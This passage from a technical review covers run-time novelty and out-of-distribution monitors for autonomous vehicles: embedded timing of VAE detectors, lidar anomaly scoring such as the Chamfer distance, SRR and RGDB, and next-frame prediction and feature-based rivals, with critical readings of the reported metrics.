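| VAE, reconstruction error | 346.5 ms | 101.0 MB | 492.0 ms | 25.5 MB |
| Beta-VAE, early version | 230.5 ms | 14.3 MB | 20.6 ms | 3.7 MB |
| Optical flow, reduced | 149.4 ms | 8.7 MB | 58.3 ms | 2.4 MB |

The beta-VAE ran 32 times slower on the Pi than on the workstation. Quantisation then made the beta-VAE 11 times faster but slowed the reconstruction detector by 42%. Most of the detector's decoder could not run on the Edge TPU, so intermediate results went back to the Pi over USB, which took more time than the accelerator saved. The conversion software also could not handle some of the pooling layers, and removing them had already made the detector's network larger than the workstation version. The slowdown is therefore specific to this accelerator and its software, but it shows that shrinking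 a network's file does not always make the network faster.

Speeding up the flow detector also reduced its accuracy. The full version took about half a second on the Pi, so Feng and colleagues cut its input from six flow fields to one. At a 95% true positive rate, precision fell from 74% to 55% for rain added to nuScenes images, and from 79% to 37% for hazardous motion in Synthia with the detector trained on nuScenes. These losses came from the shorter input alone, and quantisation then lowered performance a little further.

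### Late alarms on a small robot

In *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021), Yuhas, Feng and colleagues tested how such delays affect a moving vehicle. They used a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot from the teaching platform Duckietown, with a Raspberry Pi 3B+ as its only computer. A simple lane-following program steered the robot, and a beta-VAE detector could stop its motors. The robot made ten runs with each of four kinds of obstacle, starting each run 70 centimetres from an obstacle in its lane.

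The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs and hit the obstacle in the other five. Its median stopping position was 14.5 centimetres from the obstacle. In all five collisions, the camera had captured an image before the impact that scored above the threshold, but the detector finished processing it too late.

The detector's median time was 0.542 seconds, more than twice what Feng and colleagues measured for a similar network on the same kind of computer. Sharing the Pi with the camera and steering programs probably explains part of the difference. The times also varied widely. The last two detector runs before each collision both took longer than the median, and in the worst case they took 1.202 and 1.328 seconds. If a hazard had appeared just after the first of those two runs began, the detector would have taken 2.53 seconds to report it, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 51 metres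 in that time. The Pi ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program gets processor time, so Yuhas, Feng and colleagues recommend a real-time operating system for safety-critical uses.

They then replayed the recorded scores with other thresholds. A lower threshold would have stopped the robot farther from the obstacle and avoided some collisions, but it would also have caused more stops outside the risk zone, the area in which an obstacle is an immediate threat. They count these early stops as false positives, although the obstacle was already in view and the detector may have recognised it correctly. A higher threshold would have stopped the robot closer to the obstacle, where a slow detector run is more likely to cause a collision.

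The threshold was already low, at the 80th percentile of nominal scores, so about one nominal image in five would exceed it. At one result every 0.542 seconds, a robot on a clear track would stop about every 2.7 seconds. None of the 40 runs took place on a clear track, so the trial did not measure these false stops. Only two runs ended outside the risk zone, which suggests that the score rose as the obstacle came closer. But the 87.5% success rate depends on a threshold that would be impractical for ordinary driving.

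### Fitting the detector to its hardware

Yuhas and colleagues turned these trade-offs into a design procedure:

1. Developers set a minimum AUROC, a maximum response time and a frame rate.
2. They choose a type of detector, tune its network and adapt it to the hardware. The Edge TPU, for example, could not run the beta-VAE's leaky ReLU units, which let some negative values through. With ordinary ReLU units, the encoder could no longer output log σ², which is often negative, so Yuhas and colleagues made it output σ² instead.
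3. A genetic algorithm searches for the best way to prepare the images. It tries combinations of image size, resizing method and colour or greyscale, and makes new candidates from the best ones. Separate searches cover small, medium and large images, so that some of the candidates are likely to be fast.
4. Developers quantise the best candidate from each search and measure its AUROC again.
5. They run these versions on the intended computer, with different ways of dividing the work among its processor cores, and keep one that meets all the requirements.

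The search does not change the network's layers. Feng and colleagues had separately found that, with the same code size, four convolutional blocks detected hazardous motion and rain better than three.

For the beta-VAE, the search maximised the harmonic mean of the AUROCs for rain and brightness, which penalises a detector that works for only one of them. The images came from a Duckietown track, with artificial rain and changes in brightness. Colour images of 26 by 26 pixels gave 0.823 for brightness but 0.5 for rain, for a harmonic mean of 0.62 and an ordinary mean of 0.66.

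| Input to the beta-VAE | Harmonic mean AUROC, 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224, colour (original) | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| 212 × 212, greyscale | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| 86 × 86, greyscale | 0.813 | 0.834 |
| 29 × 29, greyscale | 0.802 | 0.817 |

Yuhas and colleagues report a 37.5% shorter response time with a 3.5% loss of AUROC, which matches the results for the 29-pixel version in 32-bit. That version's image contains 179 times fewer values than the original, so most of the remaining time must come from work that does not shrink with the image, such as computing the p-values and passing data between programs. Half precision (16-bit) was usually slower than 32-bit on a Jetson Nano's graphics processor, probably because converting the numbers took time.

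The flow detector gained more, with its response time falling by 51.2% and its AUROC by 0.7%. On the Jetson Nano, the original version could process 20 frames a second and the smallest 8-bit version 40, but only if the computer did nothing else.

The search needs novel images to compute an AUROC, so it favours the kind of novelty in those images. Rain and brightness changes remain visible when an image is shrunk heavily, but a small hazard does not. In a 29-by-29 image, the half-metre box from the earlier example would cover about five pixels at 10 metres and a tenth of a pixel at 70 metres. Yuhas and colleagues did not test unfamiliar objects.

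### Sharing a processor with an emergency brake

A monitor that meets its own deadline can still make the car less safe by delaying the perception network. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore designed the two together for an emergency braking system. An object detector, YOLOv7-tiny, was used to detect vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA images, and a monitor checked for artificial rain heavier than in training. The car braked if either raised an alarm. Both ran on the graphics processor of a Jetson Nano, which could handle only one at a time. The monitor ran first, because the object detector would otherwise have occupied the processor for nearly the whole period.

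If either network missed its deadline, the system discarded that network's work and took no action in response. Yuhas and Easwaran chose this rule to limit false alarms, but it means a late monitor gives no protection. Hodge and colleagues recommend also monitoring the model's latency at run time, and a system that did so could treat a missed deadline as a reason for caution.

Yuhas and Easwaran measured the risk per frame as

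R = 3 · P(no braking when needed) + 1 · P(braking when not needed)

The weights reflect a judgement that a missed stop can cause a head-on collision and a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. The search varied the input sizes of both networks and the type of monitor. It excluded designs that used more of the processor, on average, than the best object detector alone.

| Version | Frames per second | Object detector's input | Monitor's input | Risk |
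|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 4 | 192 × 192 | None | 0.634 |
| With monitor | 4 | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 0.210 |
| With monitor | 3 | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 0.274 |

At four frames a second, the best design gave the object detector smaller images to free compute for the monitor. A beta-VAE always did better than a reconstruction detector, which missed too many deadlines. No design met the limits at five frames a second. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 5 metres before the 250-millisecond deadline.

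The paper's headline figure, a 42.3% reduction in risk, is the drop from 0.634 to 0.210, which is 67% of the original risk. But more than half of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which would have occurred in more than one test frame in ten.

The measure also counts braking as correct whenever a vehicle or pedestrian is in view, however far away, which in a busy town may be most of the time. A system that braked in every frame would have a risk equal to the share of frames without such an object, and Yuhas and Easwaran don't report this share. The experiment shows that the monitor and the object detector compete for time, but it gives a poor idea of how much safer the car would be.

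The monitor shares the vehicle's compute with the object detector. The detector takes longer when it finds more candidate objects, so the monitor may have the least time in crowded scenes.

### The load from six high-resolution cameras

A brief search found no timing from 2025 or 2026 of a reconstruction monitor on a current automotive processor. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) describes timing tests on the old Jetson Nano of a small encoder trained to imitate a larger one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers a traffic-sign recognition system running on a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. That board costs $399, draws 7 to 25 watts and can perform up to 33 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 67 trillion for networks in which many weights are zero.

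A rough estimate is still possible from the size of the networks. The four convolutional layers of Ramakrishna and colleagues' encoder need about 40,800 multiplications per input pixel, each followed by an addition. For six cameras with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and ten frames a second, that makes 10 trillion operations a second. The table assumes that:

- a decoder costs as much as the encoder
- one step of diffusion costs as much as both together
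- per-frame optimisation, as in likelihood regret, takes 100 steps, each with one pass forwards and one backwards through the decoder

The last column assumes that the board draws 25 watts at its full rate of 33 trillion.

| Method | Trillion operations a second | Share of the board's capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 10 | 31% | 8 W |
| Encoder and decoder | 20 | 62% | 15 W |
| Encoder and ten reconstructions | 112 | 3.4 times | 85 W |
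| Diffusion, 50 steps | 1,015 | 31 times | 770 W |
| Per-frame optimisation, 100 steps | 2,040 | 62 times | 1,500 W |

These figures are probably too low, because programs rarely reach a processor's full rate and the estimate leaves out moving data in and out of memory. The power column is hard to check, because Yuhas and colleagues left power consumption to future work and the other timing studies report no energy use for a monitor.

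Shrinking the images reduces computation far more than leaving out the decoder. At 320 by 192 pixels, the size Henriksson and colleagues used for their VAE, every figure in the table falls by a factor of 34. An encoder and decoder would then use about 2% of the board's capacity, and diffusion about 90%. Fog would still be visible at this size, but the box at 70 metres would cover only about eight pixels.

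## Reconstruction error on lidar, since 2021

A lidar sweep contains much less data than the images from six high-resolution cameras. The sensor sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from how long the reflections take to return. With 64 beams and 2,048 measurements per beam, a sweep has 131,072 distances, about a sixteenth of the number of pixels in one 1,920 by 1,080 image. Because the sensor supplies its own light, darkness doesn't make a sweep unfamiliar, but rain, fog and snow can. A monitor can treat the sweep as a set of points or as an image, and each form needs its own measure of reconstruction error.

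### Comparing two sets of points

A point set lists the position (x, y, z) of every reflection in no particular order, so a monitor cannot simply subtract the tenth rebuilt point from the tenth original one. The Chamfer distance instead compares each point with its nearest neighbour in the other set. For an original set S and a rebuilt set S′, it is

d(S, S′) = (1/|S|) · Σ min ‖x − x′‖ + (1/|S′|) · Σ min ‖x′ − x‖

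The first sum runs over the points x in S and the second over the points x′ in S′. Each minimum is over the points of the other set.

Suppose a sweep has three road points at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), in metres, and one point on an object at (1, 0, 1). A decoder trained only on empty roads returns just the three road points. The object's point lies 1 metre from the nearest rebuilt point, so the first term is 1/4 and the second is 0. If the road were empty and the decoder added the object's point, the first term would be 0 and the second 1/4. The formula needs both terms because each detects only one of these errors.

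The Chamfer distance ignores how many points lie in each place. If the original has two points at 0 and two at 1, and the rebuilt set has three at 0 and one at 1, the distance is zero. The earth mover's distance, which gives every point its own partner, is 1, but it takes more computation. *Deep Unsupervised Learning of 3D Point Clouds via Graph Topology Inference* (2019) states that the Chamfer distance is less informative when one set has only a few points, and uses the larger of the distances in the two directions instead of their sum.

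### Range images and missing returns

A range image arranges the same measurements in a grid. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *SLiDE*, place a point (x, y, z) as follows:

- column: u = (π − atan2(y, x)) / δ, where atan2(y, x) is the point's horizontal angle and δ is the angle between columns
- row: v = the number of the laser that measured the point
- value: r = √(x² + y² + z²)

With 2,048 columns, δ is 2π / 2,048, or about 0.18 degrees. The point (10, 10, −1) is 14.2 metres away at a horizontal angle of π/4, which puts it in column 768. An ordinary image autoencoder can then rebuild the grid, and the monitor can use the squared error.

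Some cells have no distance because the pulse never came back, for example when it went into the sky. If software stores these cells as zero, they can dominate the score. If a network outputs 40 metres for one such cell, that cell adds 1,600 to the sum of squared errors, more than the whole sweep would add if every distance were wrong by 10 centimetres.

A mask m, equal to 1 where there is a return and 0 elsewhere, removes these cells from the error:

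error = Σ m · (r − r′)² / Σ m

But a missing return can itself be a warning. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes a case in which heavy rain absorbed so much laser light that one sensor recorded far fewer points. A reconstruction error that masks out missing returns ignores the lost points. It might even fall, since the distant points that are hardest to rebuild are probably among the first to disappear.

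The decoder can instead output a probability p that each cell has a return. A cell without a return then adds −log(1 − p) to the score, and a cell with a return adds −log p plus the negative log-likelihood of its distance. With natural logarithms, an empty sky cell (p = 0.02) adds 0.02, while an empty road cell (p = 0.98) adds 3.9.

An autoencoder trained on photographs needs adapting to reconstruct lidar data well. *MObI* (2025), a method for inserting objects into recorded drives, applies the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion to lidar range images. The reconstruction errors were unsatisfactory at first, so the developers rescaled the inputs and fine-tuned the network.

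Small objects cover even fewer cells in a range image than pixels in a photograph. A box half a metre wide and high, 50 metres away, spans 0.57 degrees, or about three columns. If the 64 beams are spread evenly over 27 degrees, it spans one or two rows, so it fills four or five cells on average. If the sensor is 1.8 metres above the road, a beam that hits the middle of the box would reach the road 8 metres farther on if the box were not there. Reconstructing the box as empty road gives large errors in these few cells, but raises the mean absolute error over the sweep by only about 0.3 millimetres. For comparison, *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments* (2020) reports an average error of 0.388 metres per point for a VAE on a field robot.

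### Edges, foliage and distant points

Scoring each point separately avoids the averaging, but ordinary outdoor points can have large errors too. Bae and colleagues met this problem when they used reconstruction to remove snowflakes from lidar sweeps. Their first network predicts the distances of randomly blanked cells from the surrounding ones. A second network receives the intact range image and estimates how large that error would be. For a blanked cell with error e and an estimate φ from the second network, the loss is

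√2 · e / exp(φ) + φ

For a given e, the loss is lowest when exp(φ) = √2 · e, so φ rises with the logarithm of the expected error. Only the second network runs after training, and it marks a point as snow if φ exceeds a threshold.

At the edge of an object, a blanked cell may have two plausible distances. If a car is 10 metres away and the wall behind it is 30 metres away, a network that minimises squared error and assigns them equal probability returns 20 metres, which is wrong by 10 metres either way. Bae and colleagues had the network predict three distances and counted only the error of the closest one. This raised the IoU between the flagged points and the real snow from 66% to 80%.

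Trees were harder to rebuild than roads and cars, though easier than snow. The estimated difficulty also rose with distance because the points become sparser. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams from the 64-beam sensor described above hit a flat road about 10 metres apart. Bae and colleagues corrected for this by grouping the points into one-metre distance bands and subtracting each band's 20th-percentile score from all the scores in that band.

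The test used nuScenes sweeps with real snow points added. A filter based only on point density reached an IoU of 34%, and a network trained on 23,908 labelled sweeps reached 84%. In light snow, more than a third of the points that the self-supervised method flagged were not snow. Unlike a novelty alarm, the method learned from snowy sweeps. It can still detect snow because even a network trained on many snowflakes cannot predict the position of a single one.

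### A VAE for single objects

An early test of reconstruction error on point sets scored isolated objects rather than outdoor scenes. *Toward Unsupervised 3D Point Cloud Anomaly Detection using Variational Autoencoder* (Masuda, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which Bogdoll and colleagues date to 2021. The objects came from seven classes, such as cars, chairs and lamps, in ShapeNet, a collection of computer models. Masuda and colleagues sampled 2,048 points from each object and treated one class at a time as the anomaly.

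The encoder compresses an object to a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder deforms a sphere into the rebuilt shape. The average AUROC was 0.763 with the Chamfer distance as the score. It was 0.931 for chairs but only 0.382 for rifles, which is worse than chance, because the VAE rebuilt rifles with little error despite never having trained on them. A thin shape may also keep the distances between original and rebuilt points small.

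Masuda and colleagues compared several novelty scores with the decoder's output fixed at 2,048 points. The Chamfer distance averaged 0.741, the earth mover's distance 0.669 and the latent code's divergence from the prior 0.621. Adding the divergence to the Chamfer distance lowered the average to 0.700. *Point Cloud Novelty Detection Based on Latent Representations* (2024) nevertheless uses the latent code, scoring it with a separate one-class classifier. In that paper, a plain autoencoder worked better than a VAE because its codes were more spread out.

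These tests differ greatly from a road scene. As Bogdoll and colleagues point out, a vehicle's lidar records the whole surroundings, so another system must find and extract each object, even an unfamiliar one, before the VAE can score it. The lidar also records only the side of an object facing the sensor, and a distant object may return five points instead of 2,048. Masuda's score applies to one object, and the experiments don't show how well it would work for a whole sweep.

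### Whole-sweep scores for weather and sensor faults

Rain, fog and electrical faults can affect the entire sweep, so a single score per sweep suits them better. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a learned method by Zhang and colleagues that turns each sweep into an image of reflection intensity. Like Deep SVDD, the method scores a sweep by its distance from a central point and reconstructs nothing, but it also trains on rainy sweeps, which the network learns to place far from that point. In simulation, the score's rank correlation with rainfall reached 0.82.

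*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* proposes a measure that needs no training. It divides the range image into blocks and calculates the spatial autocorrelation of the N distances in each:

I = (N / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (rᵢ − r̄)(rⱼ − r̄) / Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Here r̄ is the average distance in the block, wᵢⱼ is a weight for the pair of points i and j, and W is the sum of the weights. Solid surfaces raise I because they give neighbouring beams similar distances, while scattered droplets lower it. The paper gives two choices of weight. The useful one is 1 divided by the squared angle between the beams. The other weights all pairs equally, which makes I equal −1/(N − 1) whatever the distances are, because the deviations from the average sum to zero.

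Four neighbouring beams with distances of 10, 10, 20 and 20 metres give I = 0.11. The sequence 10, 20, 10, 20 has the same variance but gives −0.72. A single isolated point counts as −1.

The measure also multiplies I by a factor that grows when the reflections are weaker than normal. A factor of 1.65, for example, would lower the score of −0.72 to −1.19. The factor helped with a sensor whose rain noise formed clusters, which autocorrelation alone had missed. But in a block with a positive I, it raises the score, so weak reflections score better than normal ones. The whole-sweep score is the average over all blocks.

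The test covered more than 10,000 miles of driving by trucks with two types of lidar. Of about 82,800 sweeps, roughly 16,250 scored below −0.4, and all but 250 of these contained visible noise, mostly from rain, fog or dust. The score also dropped for about ten seconds when a lidar with faulty shielding passed a mobile-phone mast. If all the sweeps that scored −0.4 or higher were clean, the false-alarm rate was about 0.4%, or about 13 false alarms an hour at one check a second. Nearby vehicles, power lines and vegetation caused over 95% of the false alarms.

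The researchers judged only sweeps below −0.4, so the share of noisy sweeps that the measure missed is unknown. The noisy sweeps made up about 19% of the total, although only 7% of the recording hours had rain or fog. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to dust or other noise.

This statistic is a hard baseline to beat for a reconstruction monitor that only has to detect bad weather. It needs no training recordings, although engineers must set the normal intensity for each type of lidar. It cannot recognise an unfamiliar solid object, because a sofa reflects neighbouring beams as consistently as a car does. None of the lidar studies in this section compares a whole-sweep reconstruction score with it on the road.

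### Objects on the road, scored point by point

Research on detecting unfamiliar objects has moved to scoring individual points. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for this task, recorded with a 128-beam lidar. It has 70 sequences with objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on the road. Of these, 19 are for validation and 51 for testing. The researchers staged 68 of the sequences, and the other two show objects encountered in normal traffic. Two further sequences without anomalies provide training and validation data for ordinary scenes.

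A sweep has around 100,000 points, and only a few dozen belong to an anomaly. The labels extend to 150 metres, but the evaluation stops at 50 metres and leaves out objects with fewer than five points. The benchmark therefore does not measure detection of obstacles at 70 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 120 km/h.

Nekrasov and colleagues adapted several image methods to lidar. The best, an ensemble of three segmentation networks, reached an AUROC of 0.867 on the test sequences but an average precision of only 5.2%. The networks often assigned a familiar class to the unfamiliar object with high confidence; for example, one labelled a chair as a vehicle.

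*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) raised the test result to 15.0% without reconstruction. Its network, LIDO, learns a typical feature vector for each known class. A point gets a high anomaly score if its features are far from all these vectors and the network's classification of it is uncertain. A second part of the network is trained to give points from known classes long feature vectors, so a short vector also counts as evidence of an anomaly. LIDO took 38 milliseconds per sweep on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 287 for the ensemble running in parallel.

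LIDO's average precision was 27.5% on the validation sequences, almost twice the test figure. On nuScenes sweeps with one artificial object inserted, it reached only 6.8%, while the ensemble reached 18.3%. LIDO's lead on one dataset therefore did not carry over to another sensor and kind of scene.

### Reading the pattern of the residuals

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, brought reconstruction back to this task. They argue that the size of a point's error is ambiguous. Ordinary variation can make it large, and a small error can hide an unusual combination of features. Their reconstruction branch, called Structured Residual Reasoning (SRR), therefore also examines the pattern of the error:

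1. A network pretrained with LIDO's method computes a feature vector for each small block of space.
2. A decoder rebuilds the vector with the help of six learned prototypes of normal features, much as MemAE used its stored codes.
3. SRR scales the original and rebuilt vectors to length 1 and subtracts them. The result is a residual r of 384 numbers.
4. It compares r with the residuals from normal sweeps, then refines the score using earlier sweeps and neighbouring points.

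The comparison in step 4 uses the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which Denouden and colleagues had applied to latent codes. SRR takes the mean and covariance from the normal residuals and usually adds a tenth of the average variance to each variance. Suppose a residual had only two numbers, and on normal sweeps each had mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The residuals (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 10, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

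SRR then uses the vehicle's recorded position to align up to four earlier sweeps with the current one. If it finds matching points, it mixes their scores into the current one, which reduces random fluctuations. It also averages over nearby points. Another small network uses the rings around a point to predict what kind of feature should appear there. If the actual feature is improbable and the point's score is already high, SRR raises the score further.

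The table gives the results on the STU validation sequences as Jiang and colleagues added each part. All figures are per-point scores.

| Score | Average precision | False positive rate at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the residual | 68.9% | 9.84% |
| With covariance | 76.1% | 1.94% |
| With earlier sweeps | 83.6% | 0.85% |
| With neighbouring points | 84.0% | 0.70% |
| With the surroundings check | 84.5% | 0.70% |
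| With surface corrections | 85.1% | 0.69% |

Covariance and earlier sweeps account for most of the gain. Another experiment supports the argument about size and pattern. Training the decoder to rebuild features at two scales instead of one lowered average precision from 60.4% to 55.0% for the plain residual, but raised it from 63.8% to 72.9% for the covariance score.

Even the plain residual scored far above LIDO, but Jiang and colleagues had trained the decoder to reconstruct artificial anomalies badly. They made these anomalies by raising patches of ground into bumps and placing boxes, cylinders and other solids on the road. SRR needs no class labels for the STU sweeps, but its pretrained network was trained on labelled data. SRR therefore requires more kinds of training data than a monitor trained only on nominal sweeps.

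### Guiding the semantic branch

The full system, RGDB, adds a semantic branch that predicts each point's class and is trained to detect the artificial anomalies directly. The branch adjusts its anomaly score by class, so a bump can count as anomalous on a road but normal in vegetation.

The reconstruction branch guides it during training. Let v be the semantic branch's score, y the correct answer (1 for an artificial anomaly, 0 for a normal point), and e the evidence from the covariance score, positive for an anomaly and negative for a normal point. The loss is

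½ · [BCE(v, y) + BCE(v + e, y)]

where BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Suppose an anomaly has v = 1 but e = −2, because the decoder rebuilt it too well. The semantic branch alone gives it a probability of 73%, while the sum gives only 27%. The second term therefore pushes v higher to make up for the reconstruction branch's mistake. Training also gives such points more weight, along with normal points that have large residuals. The loss does not change the reconstruction branch.

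The branches find different objects. When versions of the two were trained separately and each set to flag 0.1% of normal points, SRR missed 497 objects and the semantic branch missed 678. SRR found at least one point on 249 of the objects that the semantic branch missed, and the semantic branch did so for 68 of the objects that SRR missed.

Guided training raised the semantic branch's average precision from 63.9% to 83.3%. This overstates the benefit, because the unguided branch had reached 87.3% earlier in training before deteriorating. Stopping sooner would have worked better than guidance for this branch, but developers would need labelled anomalies to know when to stop. Guidance raised the combined score's average precision less, from 86.8% to 88.5%. Grouping points into objects and raising the scores of the points in them brought it to 90.0%.

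### How the lidar detectors compare

The next table adds three detectors. REL, from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), compares a network's outputs for known classes with outputs trained to represent anomalies. NDP, from *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), corrects for the network being more confident about some classes than others. COVAL learns from pairs of sweeps with and without artificially hidden regions. Jiang and colleagues compiled the figures, which all come from the validation sequences. The first two columns are per-point scores. An object counts as found if its IoU with the predicted outline exceeds 50%.

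| Detector | Average precision | False positive rate at 95% true positive rate | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 6.9% | 37.3% | 17.7% |
| REL | 10.7% | 9.60% | 49.3% |
| LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% | 31.9% |
| NDP | 74.2% | 1.43% | 50.5% |
| SRR | 85.1% | 0.69% | 60.3% |
| COVAL | 89.0% | 0.13% | 67.9% |
| RGDB | 90.0% | 0.08% | 65.7% |

RGDB's average precision is one percentage point higher than COVAL's, but COVAL finds slightly more objects. Only RGDB and SRR use earlier sweeps as well as the current one. Without earlier sweeps, SRR's average precision was 76.1%, close to NDP's. LIDO had a further disadvantage because it was trained on a different dataset with a 64-beam lidar. Jiang and colleagues report no results for the test sequences, on which LIDO's average precision had fallen by almost half.

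A false positive rate of 0.08% still means about 80 ordinary points wrongly flagged in a sweep of 100,000, more than a typical STU object contains. Grouping the points helps, but RGDB still produced 331 false detections in 1,960 sweeps, or about one in every six sweeps. Some of these may be real objects that it outlined badly, which the benchmark also counts as false. At ten sweeps per second, a vehicle that stopped for every detection could face more than one false alarm per second.

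## Next-frame prediction and pretrained features as rivals, 2024 to 2026

A reconstruction network receives the frame it must rebuild, so it can copy a novel object without having learned anything about it. Some monitors instead predict the next frame from earlier ones and use the prediction error as the novelty score. Others compare the frame's features with those of nominal frames, often extracting the features with a vision network that another organisation trained on a much wider range of images.

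### Predicting the next frame

In 2019, Bolte and colleagues applied next-frame prediction to driving, focusing on relevant object classes instead of the whole image. Yao and colleagues predicted only the boxes around objects, because the car's own motion makes whole frames harder to predict. *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues, 2024) describes this early work and combines prediction with reconstruction.

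Their detector looks for dangerous behaviour by other vehicles. They adapted it from a method for surveillance cameras:

1. An object detector draws a box around each vehicle, and software scales the contents to 32 by 32 pixels. Another network estimates the optical flow.
2. An autoencoder with memory modules, similar to MemAE, rebuilds the flow in each box.
3. A VAE predicts how the vehicle will look in the next frame, using its earlier images and the rebuilt flow.
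4. The detector combines the flow reconstruction error S_r and the prediction error S_p into one score.

The score is

S = w_r · (S_r − μ_r) / σ_r + w_p · (S_p − μ_p) / σ_p

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each error on the training data, and w_r and w_p are weights. The frame's score is the highest score of any vehicle in it, so a small vehicle does not disappear in an average.

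Bogdoll and Imhof's group trained the detector on more than 30,000 frames of ordinary driving in CARLA. They tested it on 13 drives in which the vehicle ahead sometimes brakes suddenly, taken from AnoVox, a benchmark of simulated anomalies. The table shows how the weights affected the result when the detector received the true boxes from the simulator. AUROC is measured over whole frames and the false positive rate over pixels.

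| Weight on flow reconstruction | Weight on prediction | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.791 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.791 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.762 | 4.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.692 | 96.7% |

Reconstruction alone did better than prediction alone, and adding prediction brought no gain. The researchers still kept both, weighting the flow error by 10 and the prediction error by 0.1. If the flow error is two standard deviations above its mean and the prediction error is four above its own, the score is 20 + 0.4, so prediction hardly affects it.

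Another of their experiments favours prediction. Before they fine-tuned the two networks together, the flow autoencoder alone reached an AUROC of 0.675, and the full detector reached 0.810. A component with so little weight could hardly produce such a gain, so the two experiments are difficult to reconcile. The autoencoder also reconstructs motion, not camera frames.

With boxes from a real object detector, the AUROC fell from 0.791 to 0.670. In heavy rain the object detector sometimes missed the vehicle ahead, which left nothing to score. The experiments compare only versions of the same system, so they don't show whether a simple time-to-collision calculation would have detected the braking just as well.

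### Why ordinary motion causes surprise

A predictor can have a large error even if it has learned ordinary driving perfectly. Let x be a pixel's value in the next frame and x̂ the prediction. For a given set of earlier frames, the expected squared error is

E[(x − x̂)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − x̂)²

Better training can reduce the second term to zero. The variance remains, because the earlier frames don't determine what other drivers will do.

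Suppose a pixel will show a dark car (0.2) if the vehicle ahead drives straight on, which it does 90% of the time, and grey road (0.6) if it turns. A next-frame predictor minimizes its expected squared error by predicting 0.24. The squared error is then 0.0016 if the vehicle drives on and 0.13 if it turns, which is 81 times as high. An autoencoder receives the frame that shows what the vehicle did, so it does not face this uncertainty.

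The hybrid detector often gave high scores to turning vehicles, but with the chosen weights, most of the score came from flow reconstruction. Turns may therefore have scored highly because their flow was less common in the training data, rather than because they were hard to predict.

A model could predict several possible futures and count only the error of the closest one, as Bae and colleagues did for snow in lidar sweeps. This would lower the score of ordinary turns, but it would also lower the score of hard braking if one of the predicted futures included it.

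Prediction also doesn't fully prevent copying. If a sofa has been in view for five frames, a network can place it in the sixth by continuing its apparent motion, without having learned what belongs on a road. Prediction error should therefore be better at detecting unusual behaviour than unusual objects. SelfOracle's LSTM, which predicted whole frames, offers little evidence for or against this because its alarm threshold was too high.

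### World models as anomaly detectors

A driving world model predicts how the scene will change depending on what the vehicle does. This makes the vehicle's own turns easier to predict, though other drivers' decisions remain uncertain. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives an overview of possible designs and relates the parts of such models to earlier detectors based on prediction, reconstruction and latent codes.

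*UMAD* (2024) applies the idea using MUVO, a world model trained on several kinds of sensor data from CARLA. A separate segmentation network divides the image into regions without class labels, which helps locate the anomaly. Training uses no examples of anomalies. On AnoVox, the method's false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 36.90% lower than the previous best.

A reduction in false alarms does not show how many remain. The AnoVox benchmark also tests detection in simulated scenes rather than run-time monitoring in a moving car. Its result therefore supports world models as anomaly detectors, but whether they are useful as run-time alarms remains an open question.

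### Learning to tell every frame apart

Feature-based monitors have a more direct comparison with reconstruction on real roads. Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues used instance discrimination in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning* (2020). Their network treats every training image as a class of its own and learns to identify it among all the others. If v is the feature vector of an image and vᵢ the stored vector of training image i, both of length 1, the probability that the network assigns to image i is

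P(i | v) = exp(vᵢ · v / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · v / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the probability favours the most similar images. The network cannot separate similar images as easily as different ones, so similar scenes end up with similar features. Training needs no labels and no decoder.

The group trained the network on clear daytime images from Berkeley DeepDrive, the collection that Kratz had left out as too difficult. They scored new images by their Mahalanobis distance from the training features. These scores separated clear days, bad weather and night. An autoencoder's reconstruction errors overlapped heavily across these conditions and differed only slightly between day and night. The distance scores depended more on the weather than on the country, since images from KITTI, recorded in Germany on mostly clear days, scored as more familiar than American images of cloud, rain, fog and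 snow.

Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*. They replaced the Mahalanobis distance with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes directions spread around a mean direction μ. Its density is proportional to exp(κ · μ · v), where κ measures how tightly the training features cluster. κ is fixed after training, so the score ranks frames by the angle between v and μ. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each condition from clear daytime images.

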